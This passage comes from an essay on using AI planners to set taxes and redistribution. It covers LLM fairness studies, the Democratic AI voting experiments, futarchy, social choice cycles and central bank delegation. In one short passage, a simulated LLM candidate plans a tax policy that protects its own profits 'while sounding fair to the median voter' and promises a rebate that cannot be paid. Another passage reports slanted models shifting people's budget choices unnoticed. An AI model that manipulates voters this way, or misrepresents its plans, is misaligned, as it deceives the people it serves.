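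The form of the task may explain part of the conflict. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) studied problems such as dividing three objects between two people who value them differently. In one example, the most equal division is worth 35 to each person, another is worth 45 to the first and 65 to the second, and the division with the highest total is worth 80 and 40. People given problems of this kind often try to minimize inequality. The four models in the study rarely did so when they had to work out a division themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently chose the most equal division when given a list of options. A model that fails to find an equal division can therefore appear to prefer an unequal one. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to estimate a model's weight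 on equality that allows for such errors.

Newer models make more coherent choices. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2025) tested models released up to November 2025, including on a task that requires trading off efficiency and equality. Models that favored equality tended to show more bias toward the US Democratic Party in separate evaluations. A consistent leaning is easier to measure and disclose than an erratic one, but it's more likely to push every recommendation in the same direction.

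Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Social Policy of Large Language Models*, came closest to testing models on a real budget. They asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among twelve areas. On average, the models gave pensions about 15 percent, when the actual share is 40 to 45 percent, and housing more than 8 percent, when the actual share is about 2 percent.

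That comparison probably exaggerates the models' bias. The instructions mentioned housing problems in both countries, and the twelve areas included education and justice, although the official shares leave almost no room for either. A departure from an existing budget also isn't always a mistake, since governments owe pensions that they might not promise today. The differences between models are harder to dismiss, because all four received the same instructions. For Spain, Claude gave pensions 25.6 percent and GPT-4o gave them 7.9 percent. In a budget of $390 billion, choosing one supplier over the other would change pension spending by about $69 billion.

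A model learns from an enormous range of human writing, but people who write online are not a representative sample of taxpayers. Companies then adjust their models using ratings of the answers, and Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, argues that the owners' values enter most explicitly at that stage. Leaving the final decision to an official is only a partial safeguard. Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán cite experiments in which people who talked with a politically slanted model shifted their budget choices toward its slant, largely without noticing.

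### The people affected

Kasy is less concerned with what the right weights are than with who chooses them. In Kasy's view, AI systems usually cause controversy because people disagree about the goal, and seldom because the system failed to reach it. Almost any automated decision creates winners and losers, and in practice whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy sets the goal. A company that has to maximize profit can't be relied on to choose a goal that serves everyone, however ethical its engineers are. Kasy therefore wants the people affected by a system to have a say in its goal, both to bring the goal closer to their interests and because collective self-determination is valuable in itself.

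Giving individuals control over their data would not achieve this. Kasy imagines a health insurer that learns to predict a disease from records that patients have shared under strong privacy protection. Nobody can identify a patient from the results, yet the insurer can turn away everyone who is likely to have the disease. A tax planner raises the same problem, since a citizen who withheld their data would still be taxed under the new schedule.

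Kasy argues that a national ballot every four years is not enough, and proposes panels of affected people, chosen at random like juries, or "liquid democracy", in which everyone can vote on an issue or lend their vote to someone they trust.

The argument is most persuasive for companies, whose workers and users often have no vote on the algorithms that manage them. It adds less for a finance ministry, which already answers to a parliament. It also doesn't settle what the weights should be. An income tax affects top earners, benefit claimants and future taxpayers who will inherit the public debt. These groups have reason to want different values of g, and future taxpayers can't sit on a panel. A majority of the panel may still give a minority too little weight, as survey respondents may. But panel members can question experts, listen to the people whose weight they propose to lower, and change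 their minds before they decide.

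## Letting people vote on the finished rule

A ministry could let people try a rule and then vote on whether to keep it, instead of asking them for welfare weights. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) built a planner on this principle, with winning votes as its only objective. They tested it on thousands of people who played an investment game for money.

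### The game and the planner

Four players receive coins at the start of each round. The "head" player gets 10, and the three "tail" players each get 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the version of the game. Each player privately puts some coins into a shared fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the four players. The next round starts with the same endowments.

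Koster and colleagues chose three rules that correspond to familiar political positions. Suppose the tail players have 4 coins each and contribute all of them, while the head player contributes 5 of its 10 coins. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2, and the three rules divide it as follows.

| Rule | Basis for dividing the fund | Head player gets | Each tail player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equal shares | 6.8 | 6.8 |
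| Libertarian | Coins contributed | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Fraction of endowment contributed | 3.9 | 7.8 |

Under equal shares, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 coins, so players learned to rely on what others contributed, and contributions fell. The libertarian rule removes that temptation but preserves the head player's advantage. The liberal egalitarian rule compensates for unequal endowments, but head players contributed less under it when the others were poorer, which left less to share.

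A planner needs far more games than people can play, so Koster and colleagues built simulated players. They collected games from about 4,000 people and trained neural networks to predict what a person would contribute next. They also had to simulate votes. In the early games, the best predictor of a vote was the player's payout relative to their endowment, so a simulated player voted for rule A over rule B with probability

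p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A is the player's total payout from the fund under rule A, divided by their endowment per round, and r_B is the same for rule B. If the two rules are otherwise level, five extra coins over a whole game raise a head player's chance of voting for a rule from 50 to 67 percent. For a tail player who gets 2 coins a round, the same five coins raise it to 97 percent.

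The planner was another neural network. It took in the endowments and contributions of the current round, with no memory of earlier ones, and returned each player's share of the fund. Over roughly ten million simulated games, it learned to win as many votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament among the human-designed rules and mixtures of them. The planner's rule also pays people according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute, but returns almost nothing to anyone who contributes less than about half.

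### How people voted

New participants played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, in varying order, and then voted for the rule they wanted to play under again. They knew the rules only as "referee A" and "referee B".

The rivals also included a second planner's rule and a human referee. Koster and colleagues trained the second planner on simulated players who maximize their own earnings instead of imitating people. For the role of referee, they trained 61 former players for up to an hour, let them divide the fund by hand, and paid them £2 for each vote they won.

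| Rival | All votes for the AI's rule | Tail players, unequal games | Head players, unequal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% | 72% | 44% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% | 77% | 22% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% | 50% | 56% |
| Planner trained on rational players | 57.2% | 56% | 71% |
| Human referees | 62.4% | 69% | 45% |

The last two columns pool the counts in a chart from the journal version by Koster and Balaguer's team, leaving out games in which everyone had 10 coins. (The chart's totals differ slightly from those in the text. They would put the share against the libertarian rule at 62.8 percent, for example.)

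The AI's rule beat the libertarian one because tail players outnumber head players three to one. When the tail players had 2 coins each, 85 of 105 chose the AI's rule, but only 7 of 35 head players did. In the same version, 27 of 37 head players also preferred equal sharing to the AI's rule, perhaps because it let them keep their own coins and still collect a quarter of the fund.

The split was reversed when the AI's rule faced the liberal egalitarian rule in the most unequal version. Fifty-four of 88 head players chose the AI's rule but only 108 of 264 tail players did, so it lost with 46 percent of the vote. Koster and colleagues report 47.4 percent for the two most unequal versions combined, though the chart works out to 48.8 percent. Either way, the AI's rule had no reliable lead where inequality was greatest. Its largest win over the liberal egalitarian rule, with 64.5 percent of the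 vote, came when all four players started with the same amount.

The planner's victory over human referees is less impressive given that they had practiced on only three full games and a short refresher, compared with the planner's ten million games. The referees tended to reward tail players too little for giving generously from small endowments. Professional economists with months to work on the problem would be a harder test.

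These contests worked as lotteries, although Koster and colleagues call them majoritarian elections. Each rule's chance of being played again equaled its share of the group's four votes. If three tail players wanted the AI's rule and the head player did not, the group had a 75 percent chance of playing under the AI's rule. The head player still had a 25 percent chance of getting the rival rule, and would have had none under strict majority rule. Each vote added 25 percentage points to a rule's chance, however the others voted, so nobody could gain by voting insincerely. A legislature could hardly choose a tax code this way, since a proposal with 10 percent support would have a 10 percent chance of becoming law.

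### Without a rival, and without a vote

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for researchers to choose a rival rule and a formula for predicting votes. People played two games under the same rule, which was random at first, and voted for the game they preferred. The games differed only in how people happened to behave, but the votes still gave information about which outcomes people liked. Neural networks learned to predict votes from the full record of each game, and the planner improved by competing for those votes against copies of itself.

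After seven cycles with 1,656 people, the planner arrived at a rule much like the earlier one, using about a quarter as many games. The new rule won 54.3 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. This time, the group's majority decided which rule the group played next. The two procedures led to similar rules, which is some evidence that the result reflects the players' preferences and not the choice of rival, although both used the same game.

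The reverse experiment is to maximize welfare first and then ask people what they think. In the game in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a planner hands out resources from a common pool, and whatever the players return grows by 40 percent. The planner was trained to maximize the total that players took home. In the first test, it produced about 150 percent more than the best of three simple rules. Koster and colleagues then wrote a new simple rule that imitates the planner by sharing more equally when the pool is nearly full. A retrained planner still produced a higher total than this rule, but the rule led to a more equal distribution, and players rated it as fairer and were more willing to play under it again.

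A rule that maximizes total income can therefore be less popular than another. But the players had read how the simple rule worked, whereas they had been told only what the AI was trying to achieve, so they may have preferred the simple rule partly because it had been explained to them.

### The case for a vote and the case for a welfare function

Supporters of a vote can argue that it gives everyone an equal say and spares researchers from choosing the goal. Koster and colleagues make the second point, noting that AI researchers may be biased or unrepresentative of the population. A person who loses a vote has at least had the same influence as everyone else, unlike someone who loses because an economist set η at 1.3.

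*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates arguments that voting produces better results from arguments that people are entitled to a say whatever the results. Condorcet's jury theorem is an argument of the first kind. If each voter has a 55 percent chance of being right and votes independently, the majority in a group of 101 is right about 84 percent of the time, and larger groups are right more often. The theorem assumes that one option is correct for everybody, which is rarely true of redistribution. In the investment game, by far the strongest predictor of a player's vote was which rule they expected to be better for them personally. The case for voting on redistribution therefore has to rest mainly on people's equal standing.

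Supporters of a welfare function can reply that a vote counts a small gain and a large loss equally. Suppose a new rule gives three players one more coin each and costs the fourth player ten. It wins the vote by three to one, yet the group loses seven coins overall. A welfare function can take account of the size of each gain and loss. It can also include children, future taxpayers and foreigners, who have no vote.

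These advantages depend on how someone defines the function. Equality times productivity gives the richest person a weight of zero, so it protects that person no more than a hostile majority would. Future taxpayers count only if whoever defines the function includes them. The example measures loss in coins, which are easy to compare. If the fourth player lost health or dignity instead, officials would have to estimate the loss, and people would have a reason to exaggerate.

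### The tyranny of the majority

Koster and colleagues accept that their method could favor a majority at a minority's expense, a danger known as the tyranny of the majority. They argue that this danger is less acute in their experiment because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in the game, as they do in real income distributions. They suggest building protections for minorities, like those in law, into the planner's objective. They also mention, but do not endorse, constraints that would safeguard particular groups. On DeepMind's website, they add that balancing the preferences of majorities and minorities needs more work.

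The reply about numbers applies only to a rich minority. Such a minority can be safe even without winning votes, because it can withhold money that the majority wants. In unequal games, the planner trained on rational players paid out mostly to the tail players. The head players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and the tail players ended up with less as well. People who are too ill to work have no such leverage, and a majority could cut their benefits without losing anything.

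Adding constraints would be technically easy, but someone would have to decide which groups to protect and how many votes the planner should give up to protect them. Those decisions amount to choosing welfare weights.

### Who chose the goal and the alternatives

The planner's objective already contained weights of this kind. It maximized the sum of the predicted votes, so by the formula above, the value of giving player i one more coin is

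1.4 × pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / eᵢ

where eᵢ is the player's endowment and pᵢ the chance that the player votes for the planner's rule. When two players are equally undecided, a coin for someone with an endowment of 2 counts five times as much as a coin for someone with 10. A coin for an undecided player also counts nearly three times as much as one for a player with the same endowment who is already 90 percent certain. Few welfare economists would defend giving extra weight to swing voters. The link to endowments, at least, came from how people had actually voted, which gives it a better democratic basis than a number chosen by a programmer.

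Researchers also picked the family of rival rules, and they let the planner divide the fund but not touch the coins that players had kept. Koster and colleagues present this as a safeguard because it keeps people in control. It also gives those people power over the outcome, since a rule that beats three rivals may lose to a fourth that nobody proposed.

Majority votes on how to divide money can form a cycle, in which every option loses to another. Suppose three people have 12 coins to divide. Two of them would vote to switch from (6, 6, 0) to (7, 0, 5), two would vote to switch from there to (0, 5, 7), and two would vote to switch back to (6, 6, 0). Whoever sets the order of the votes can then determine the winner. Koster and colleagues found no such cycle in their tournament, probably because none of the rules in it could single out a player by name. Tax proposals often favor particular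 groups, so cycles are likely to be more of a problem for a ministry.

### Whose votes, and what they mean

The participants were users of two crowdsourcing platforms in Britain and the United States, and could earn up to £8. Koster and colleagues recorded no personal information, so nobody can check how closely the group resembled either country's population. This matters little within the game, because the people who voted were the ones who had to play under the result. But a national tax rule shaped by the same sample would bind millions of people who never took part.

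Before voting, the players had experienced both rules for ten rounds, and after each round a screen showed what everyone had contributed and received. Voters rarely get to try two tax systems before an election. But nobody had told the players how either rule worked or that an AI had designed one of them, and Koster and colleagues concede that some might have preferred a human referee if they had known. The players had given informed consent to the experiment, and their votes were an informed judgment of its results, but this falls short of informed consent to a rule, especially one that would later apply in situations they had not seen.

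Predicted votes are further from consent than real ones. Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the AI's rule won between 51.0 and 51.9 percent of the simulated players' votes in every version of the game. Among real players, its share ranged from 46 to 64.5 percent, and they rejected it in the most unequal version, where it had won the simulated vote. Koster and colleagues sensibly used predictions to design the rule and real votes to test it.

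*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines a more ambitious use of prediction: "digital twins", language models that represent a citizen's political preferences and could act as an intermediary in democratic processes. It warns that information entering such a system can affect both the twins and the collective result. Even a perfectly accurate twin would not show that a citizen had consented, just as an accurate opinion poll does not replace an election. Citizens who vote can change their minds on the day, and they know they have made a decision.

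People may also behave differently once they know that a planner is learning from them. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants could try to sway the final rule and that nothing guarantees the training process can withstand this. The lottery made honest voting the best choice within a single game, but it doesn't protect the training data from manipulation. The players in the experiment had little reason to manipulate the data, since Koster and colleagues did their best to stop anyone from taking part twice, but taxpayers would have a strong reason. If high earners made the elasticity of top incomes look like 0.5 instead of 0.25 by reporting less income while the planner was collecting data, Diamond and Saez's formula would lower the best top rate from 73 to 57 percent, even with no weight on top earners' welfare.

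### Whether winning votes makes a rule democratic

In *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh (2022) object to the name "Democratic AI". They see the method as experimental economics combined with machine learning, and argue that democracy also requires political leadership, organized groups and public deliberation. Their most important point is that people may change their preferences after hearing others' arguments. The planner collected votes from players who could not talk to each other, so it took their preferences as fixed. If they had been able to talk, a head player might have persuaded the others that a harsh rule was unfair, or a tail player might have persuaded the head player to contribute more.

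Tacchetti and colleagues, who include several of the researchers behind Democratic AI, largely accept this criticism. They write that training on votes gives "only a limited version of democracy", and hope language technology will help people deliberate as well as vote. The criticism counts against treating the vote as sufficient, but it does not show that a welfare function would be more democratic, since a formula chosen by experts involves even less discussion among the people it affects.

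Koster and colleagues also deny that they are proposing "AI government". They describe Democratic AI as a research method, "not a recipe for deploying AI in the public sphere", and want elected representatives to keep control over which policies take effect. This answers much of the worry about consent, because the authority to impose a rule would come from the legislature and not from a few thousand players. The experimental vote would only give legislators evidence that people who tried a rule preferred it to certain alternatives, and the split between head and tail players would show who was likely to object. Legislators would still need their own reasons for imposing the rule on those who voted against it.

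## Letting people vote on the goal and leaving the means to the AI

The players in the Democratic AI experiments voted on finished rules. A government could instead ask citizens to choose the goal and let an AI planner find the rule that best serves it. This division seems sensible because most people have views about fairness but few know how a tax bracket affects working hours. However, it assumes people can decide what they want before they know how the government will pursue it.

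### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

The economist Robin Hanson proposed this division in 2000, with betting markets instead of an AI choosing the means. In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?*, Hanson (2007) argues that democracies adopt harmful policies largely because they fail to use information that people already have. Under his proposal, which he named futarchy, elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and later oversee its measurement. Speculators bet on which policies will raise measured welfare, and a policy becomes law when market prices clearly imply that it would.

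Suppose officials score welfare from 0 to 1, and someone proposes a new tax. In one market, traders buy and sell an asset that will pay the eventual score in dollars, and their trades are cancelled if the tax does not become law. In a second market, they trade the same asset, but those trades are cancelled if the tax does become law. If the price settles at 62 cents in the first market and 60 cents in the second, traders expect the tax to raise the welfare score by 0.02, so it passes.

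In his short manifesto *Futarchy*, Hanson describes the system as ideologically neutral because it could lead to extreme socialism or a minimal state, depending on what voters want and what speculators expect. The measure of welfare could start from GDP and later include leisure, health or the environment. One simple version adds up the square roots of different groups' GDP, which amounts to an inequality aversion of 0.5 between groups of equal size.

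Speculators who misjudge a policy lose their bets once officials measure the results. An AI planner can take over their task, but it has no money at stake.

### Social Environment Design

*Position* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines Hanson's idea with the AI Economist in a framework called Social Environment Design. Each round has five steps.

1. People report their preferences over a set of welfare functions, W = {w₁, …, wₗ}. The set might contain the sum, the Nash product and the minimum.

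2. A voting rule f turns the reports into one objective, w = f(θ₀, θ₁, …, θₙ), where θ₁ to θₙ are the reports of the n voters and θ₀ stands for the planner's own preferences.

3. The planner looks for the rules φ that maximize w(φ, π), where π is how people behave under those rules. A limit on how far the rules may move in one round can narrow the search.

4. The economy runs under the new rules.

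5. People vote again, and the next round begins with the economy as the last one left it.

Zhang and colleagues include θ₀ in the second step so that the objective can reflect a moral standard, or some other bias, that the voters did not supply. A legislature could use it to protect a minority, but whoever sets θ₀ also has an influence over the objective that no ordinary voter has.

Zhang and colleagues note that the framework, unlike Democratic AI, doesn't prescribe majority rule. They suggest that a different voting rule might prevent the tyranny of the majority, but they don't propose one, and they list respect for minority views among the open problems.

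Their example is an orchard with seven simulated pickers and 64 apples. A picked apple may grow back if there are others nearby, but an area that the pickers have stripped never recovers. Each picker therefore gains by picking quickly, although all of them lose if everyone does. Every 50 steps the planner taxes the harvest at three rates, for the first 10 apples, the next 10 and any above 20, and shares the revenue equally. Its objective is

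w = λ × (total apples) + (1 − λ) × (apples of the picker with the fewest)

where λ lies between 0 and 1. Each picker has a fixed level of selfishness, also between 0 and 1, and the voting rule sets λ to the average.

A person's selfishness is a poor substitute for their vote on the goal. A selfish picker with very few apples would gain from a planner that maximized the minimum, but the rule counts that picker's selfishness as support for maximizing total output.

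A λ of 0.5 is also less of a compromise than it appears, because totals are much larger numbers than minimums and so dominate the average. In the earlier four-person example, the average of total and minimum income is (40 + 10)/2 = 25 under the equal plan and (64 + 4)/2 = 34 under the unequal plan. The equal plan wins only when λ is below 0.2. If four people's selfishness were random, as it is in the orchard, their average selfishness would be below 0.2 less than 2 percent of the time.

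Zhang and colleagues published the code for the orchard but no experimental results. A follow-up, *Large Legislative Models* (Gasztowtt, Smith and colleagues, 2024), tested language models as planners in a similar orchard but fixed the goal in advance. Neither study shows how well a planner works when people vote on its goal.

### Simulated elections

The closest experiment is the "democratic" version of the LLM Economist. Before each tax year, candidates for planner publish their reasoning and a specific tax schedule, and the simulated workers elect one by majority vote. The workers choose a policy and a leader, as voters do in ordinary elections, rather than a welfare function.

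In one run described by Karten and colleagues, two workers in a society of three repeatedly installed each other as planner. Their utility stayed around $8,000, while the third worker's was about 25 percent lower. In another run, with 100 workers and three tax brackets, the leader changed almost every year. Welfare jumped when the winner had an exceptionally good tax schedule and drifted when the winner had a poor one.

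Karten and colleagues conclude that such elections can do better than a fixed optimal tax when people's preferences differ. They also write that turnover stabilizes long-run outcomes, which is hard to reconcile with a new leader resetting the tax schedule nearly every year. The experiment shows that publishing the tax schedule did not protect the third worker, but with one run of each size, it can't show how often a majority exploits a minority.

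One candidate argued in its published reasoning that lower middle tax rates and a larger research rebate would win over founders without provoking teachers, and that the plan would protect the candidate's own profits "while sounding fair to the median voter". The simulated government can change only tax rates and hands all revenue back in equal shares, so it could not have paid the research rebate.

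### Cycles and strategic votes

Majority votes on goals can go in circles, just as votes on dividing money directly can. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara have to choose among three welfare functions, and the planner finds a different best policy for each function.

| Goal | Ann's income | Ben's income | Cara's income | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 | 720 | 4 |
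| Nash product | 14 | 16 | 5 | 35 | 1,120 | 5 |
| Minimum | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 729 | 9 |

If all three vote for whichever goal gives them more, the sum beats the Nash product with the votes of Ann and Cara. The Nash product beats the minimum with the votes of Ann and Ben. The minimum beats the sum with the votes of Ben and Cara, so every goal loses to one of the others.

Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of counting ranked votes fully solves this problem. Conitzer and colleagues (2024) set out the conditions in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*. The method must work for any combination of rankings and produce a consistent group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too, and the group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. For example, people's opinions of the Nash product can't affect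 whether the group ranks the sum above the minimum. With three or more options, the only method that meets all these conditions is to follow one person's ranking whatever the others want.

Conitzer and colleagues recommend relaxing the last condition. This gives up little, but it makes the result depend on which other goals are on the list, and therefore on whoever wrote the list.

Another response is to ask people how strongly they prefer each goal. The 2024 paper *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* draws on a theorem that, under conditions much like Arrow's, some function of everyone's utilities can measure social satisfaction. But that function is itself a social welfare function, so voters would need to have chosen one already before they could count their votes on which one to choose.

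Cycles also disappear if the options lie on a single scale and all voters like an option less the further it is from their favorite. The three goals lie on a scale of inequality aversion, with the Nash product in the middle. Cara breaks the pattern by preferring both ends to the middle, because the middle policy pays her least. People who voted on principle might fit this pattern better than people who voted to raise their own incomes.

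Voters can also gain by misrepresenting what they want. Suppose they first choose between the sum and the Nash product, then between the winner and the minimum. If everyone votes honestly, the minimum wins and Ann gets 9. If Ann votes against the sum, her favorite, in the first round, the Nash product wins both rounds and she gets 14. Averaging, as in the orchard, rewards exaggeration. Someone who wants a λ of 0.6 when the others average 0.3 would get closest to it by asking for 1. Zhang and colleagues allow for untruthful reports but leave the remedy to future work.

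*Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) discusses approval voting, in which people mark every option they accept, as less open to manipulation. If Ann, Ben and Cara each approve every goal that gives them at least 9, the minimum wins with three votes, against two for the Nash product and one for the sum. Ann can still force a tie between the minimum and the Nash product by withdrawing her approval of the minimum. In *PoliticalSim* (2026), 100 simulated households vote, see the totals and vote again, a design that could help measure such strategic voting.

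### Choosing a goal without knowing the policy

Unlike Ann, Ben and Cara, real voters would not know what each goal would pay them. Someone who votes to put a high weight on people without work, for example, may not expect this to lead to benefits being withdrawn quickly as those people start to earn. *Democratic Justice, Argumentative Dialogue, And Political Legitimacy* (1998), drawing on the philosopher Thomas Christiano, holds that people have power only when they know which policies will promote their interests. By that standard, a vote between "the sum" and "the Nash product" gives most citizens very little power.

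The natural remedy is for the finance ministry to publish, before the vote, the tax rates that each goal leads to, with typical incomes for a nurse, a pensioner and a business owner. If the simulator is accurate, people would then vote knowing roughly what each goal would mean for them.

Previews let voters simply pick the goal that pays them most. Without the figures, they would have some reason to think about fairness. Hanson suspects that voters' ignorance may be partly why majority cycles cause so little trouble in practice, and that better information could make the cycles worse. Previews are still better than asking people to authorize a policy they can't foresee, but they make the vote on goals more like a vote on the policies themselves.

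Repeating the vote lets people learn from experience instead of relying on forecasts. It also lets the goal change as people's opinions change, while a planner with fixed preferences can't adapt, as *Dynamic value alignment through preference aggregation of multiple objectives* (2023) points out. But the next vote can't undo every mistake. In the orchard, one round of greedy picking can destroy trees permanently, and Zhang and colleagues' planner considers only the current round. If the pickers have voted for total output, the planner has no reason to leave apples unpicked for the sake of regrowth that would come only after the next vote.

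Hanson suggests that people's values change more slowly than their beliefs about policy, so the democratic part of the system could move slowly too. He adds a second market to guard against mistakes in the welfare measure. Traders in it bet on welfare as representatives will define it a year later, and if prices indicate that a policy would do harm under that later definition, the policy doesn't pass. This would catch an error that people were about to notice anyway, but not one that would take them ten years to discover.

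### Whether ends and means can be separated

All of these remedies assume that people's values concern results and that choosing the means is a technical matter. Tyler Cowen (2007), in *Where do I disagree with Robin Hanson?*, doubts that anyone can separate values from beliefs so easily, and expects futarchy to succeed only on "a very partial basis". He also values democracy because it lets people express themselves and holds a society together, benefits that a more efficient search for policies would not replace.

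Suppose a country votes to maximize its lowest income. An AI planner that is free to choose the means might propose a wealth tax, inspections of private bank accounts, compulsory work, or the tax on height that standard theory supports. Two citizens who voted for this goal and agree on what each measure would achieve could still disagree about whether the government should be allowed to use it. Their disagreement is about values, and the vote on the goal did not settle it.

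Hanson would put such concerns into the goal. The welfare measure could give rights violations a large negative weight, and courts could strike down policies that violate rights. But then someone has to decide how much extra income for the poorest would justify one more inspection, a question that citizens who chose "the minimum" from a short list never considered.

A goal can also contain too much. Hanson notes that representatives who want a particular road could add a term to the welfare measure that is large if the road exists and zero if it doesn't, so the speculators, or the planner, would have to recommend the road. Hanson would have courts reject such rigged definitions, and accepts that at worst the system would revert to something like ordinary democracy. But a court would find it hard to tell a rigged term from a sincere one, because a citizen who sincerely objects to bank inspections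 also wants the goal to mention a specific policy.

*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes a more flexible division, in which an AI's fundamental goals need strong endorsement, for instance through a vote, while people may delegate the rules for carrying out lower-level goals. In taxation, it is hard to say which level a decision belongs to. An economist maximizing welfare would treat a top tax rate of 73 percent as a means, but many taxpayers would regard it as a question of principle.

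The most practical reply is to restrict the means in advance. A legislature could let the planner adjust a few familiar tax rates within set limits and forbid it to propose new kinds of tax. Central banks work in a similar way, using a few instruments to pursue a goal set by others. Hanson suggests monetary policy as a good early trial for betting markets because people largely agree on what counts as a good outcome. They agree much less about redistribution, so a tax planner would need tighter limits. If it could move the top rate only between 40 and 45 percent, it would raise few new questions of principle, but the legislature would already have made most of the decision.

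## Central banks as a precedent for delegating to unelected experts

Most rich democracies already let unelected central bank officials set the short-term interest rate, which affects mortgages, jobs and prices. Economists have a precise argument for this arrangement, so it is a useful test of whether a government could let an AI planner set tax rates on similar terms.

### Why a government might tie its own hands

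The argument starts from the effect of surprise inflation on output:

y = y\* + b(p − pᵉ)

Here y is output, y\* is the level the economy can sustain, p is inflation, and pᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed on wages. If prices rise faster than expected, labor becomes cheap relative to what firms can charge, so firms hire and produce more. The government wants to minimize

loss = p²/2 + (L/2)(y − y\* − k)²

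where k is how far above the sustainable level it would like output to be, and L is the weight it puts on output relative to inflation.

Let L be 0.5, b be 1 and k be 4, with inflation and output in percent. Suppose the government promises zero inflation and everyone believes it. If it keeps the promise, its loss is 4. If it breaks the promise and creates inflation of 1.33 percent, output rises by 1.33 percent and the loss falls to 2.67. But workers and firms can foresee this. If they expect 1.33 percent, the government's best choice becomes 1.78 percent, and if they expect 1.78, it becomes 1.93. Expectations settle only at a rate the government has no wish to exceed. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

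p + Lb(b(p − pᵉ) − k) = 0

and when p equals pᵉ, this becomes

p = Lbk = 0.5 × 1 × 4 = 2

The country ends up with 2 percent inflation and no extra output. The loss is 6, compared with 4 if the government had been able to bind itself to zero inflation.

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, named this problem time inconsistency, in which the best plan stops being best once people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government says it won't build dams to protect houses on a flood plain. Once people have built there, protecting the houses becomes the better policy, and people know this when they decide where to build.

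Greater intelligence does not solve the problem, because an AI that minimized the same loss afresh every month would also arrive at 2 percent. The government needs either a way to commit itself or a decision-maker with a different objective. Kenneth Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed the second option, a "conservative" central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. The drawback appears when an unexpected event, such as an oil shortage, cuts output by 3 percent and the central banker has to decide how much inflation to accept to limit the fall in output.

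| Central banker's weight on output (L) | Average inflation | Output after the shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the same as society's | 2% | 2% below normal |
| 0.1 | 0.4% | 2.7% below normal |
| 0 | 0% | 3% below normal |

Rogoff concluded that society should choose someone more averse to inflation than itself, but not someone who cares about nothing else.

Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve, disputed the premise in *Central Banking in Theory and Practice* (1998). In his experience, central bankers did not try to push output above the sustainable level. That makes k zero, and the inflation bias disappears without any delegation. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central-Bank Independence* (1995) that a government that can't keep a promise about inflation may not keep a promise to leave the central bank alone. Delegation therefore helps only if taking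 the power back is harder than breaking the promise about inflation.

### Which decisions to delegate

In *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer (1994) distinguished goal independence, which lets a central bank choose its own aim, from instrument independence, which lets it choose how to reach an aim. They favored instrument independence alone, with others setting the aim. Britain follows this model closely. The finance minister sets a 2 percent inflation target, and a committee at the Bank of England chooses the interest rate. The Federal Reserve has more freedom. Congress told it to pursue maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed chose its own 2 percent inflation target in 2012, and no statute specifies how it should weigh its goals against each other.

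An AI planner that searches for the best tax rates under an objective written by a legislature would have only instrument independence. That makes the analogy with central banks attractive, but it doesn't show that taxation is suitable to delegate.

Alberto Alesina and Guido Tabellini modeled the choice between delegating to politicians and delegating to bureaucrats in two papers, *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007 and 2008). In their model, politicians want to win elections, while bureaucrats want to look competent to their peers and future employers. Bureaucrats do better at technical tasks where ability matters more than effort, and where politicians would be tempted by short-term gains or powerful interest groups. Politicians do better where society's preferences are uncertain or changeable, and where good policy has to compensate the losers. For example, a politician can pair a tax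 reform with higher child benefits, but an agency that controls only tax rates cannot.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, draws on political theory in *Unelected Power* (2018) to argue that a legislature may insulate an agency from everyday politics only under strict conditions. The legislature must be able to specify the agency's goal and oversee its work, and society's preferences about the goal must be reasonably stable. Delegation must solve a commitment problem, and experts must have good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work. Most importantly for taxation, the agency must not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values.

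### Whether independence lowers inflation

The early evidence fitted the theory well. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) compared 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Germany and Switzerland, with the most independent central banks, had average inflation of about 3 percent, while New Zealand and Spain, with the least independent, had about 8 percent. Independence had no clear relationship with growth or unemployment, as one would expect if inflation did not raise output in the long run.

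A correlation across 16 countries can't show that central bank independence caused lower inflation. Adam Posen argued in *Why Central Bank Independence Does Not Cause Low Inflation* (1993) that countries with a politically strong financial sector tend to have both an independent central bank and low inflation, because financial firms want both. If so, copying Germany's central bank law would not by itself bring another country's inflation down to Germany's level.

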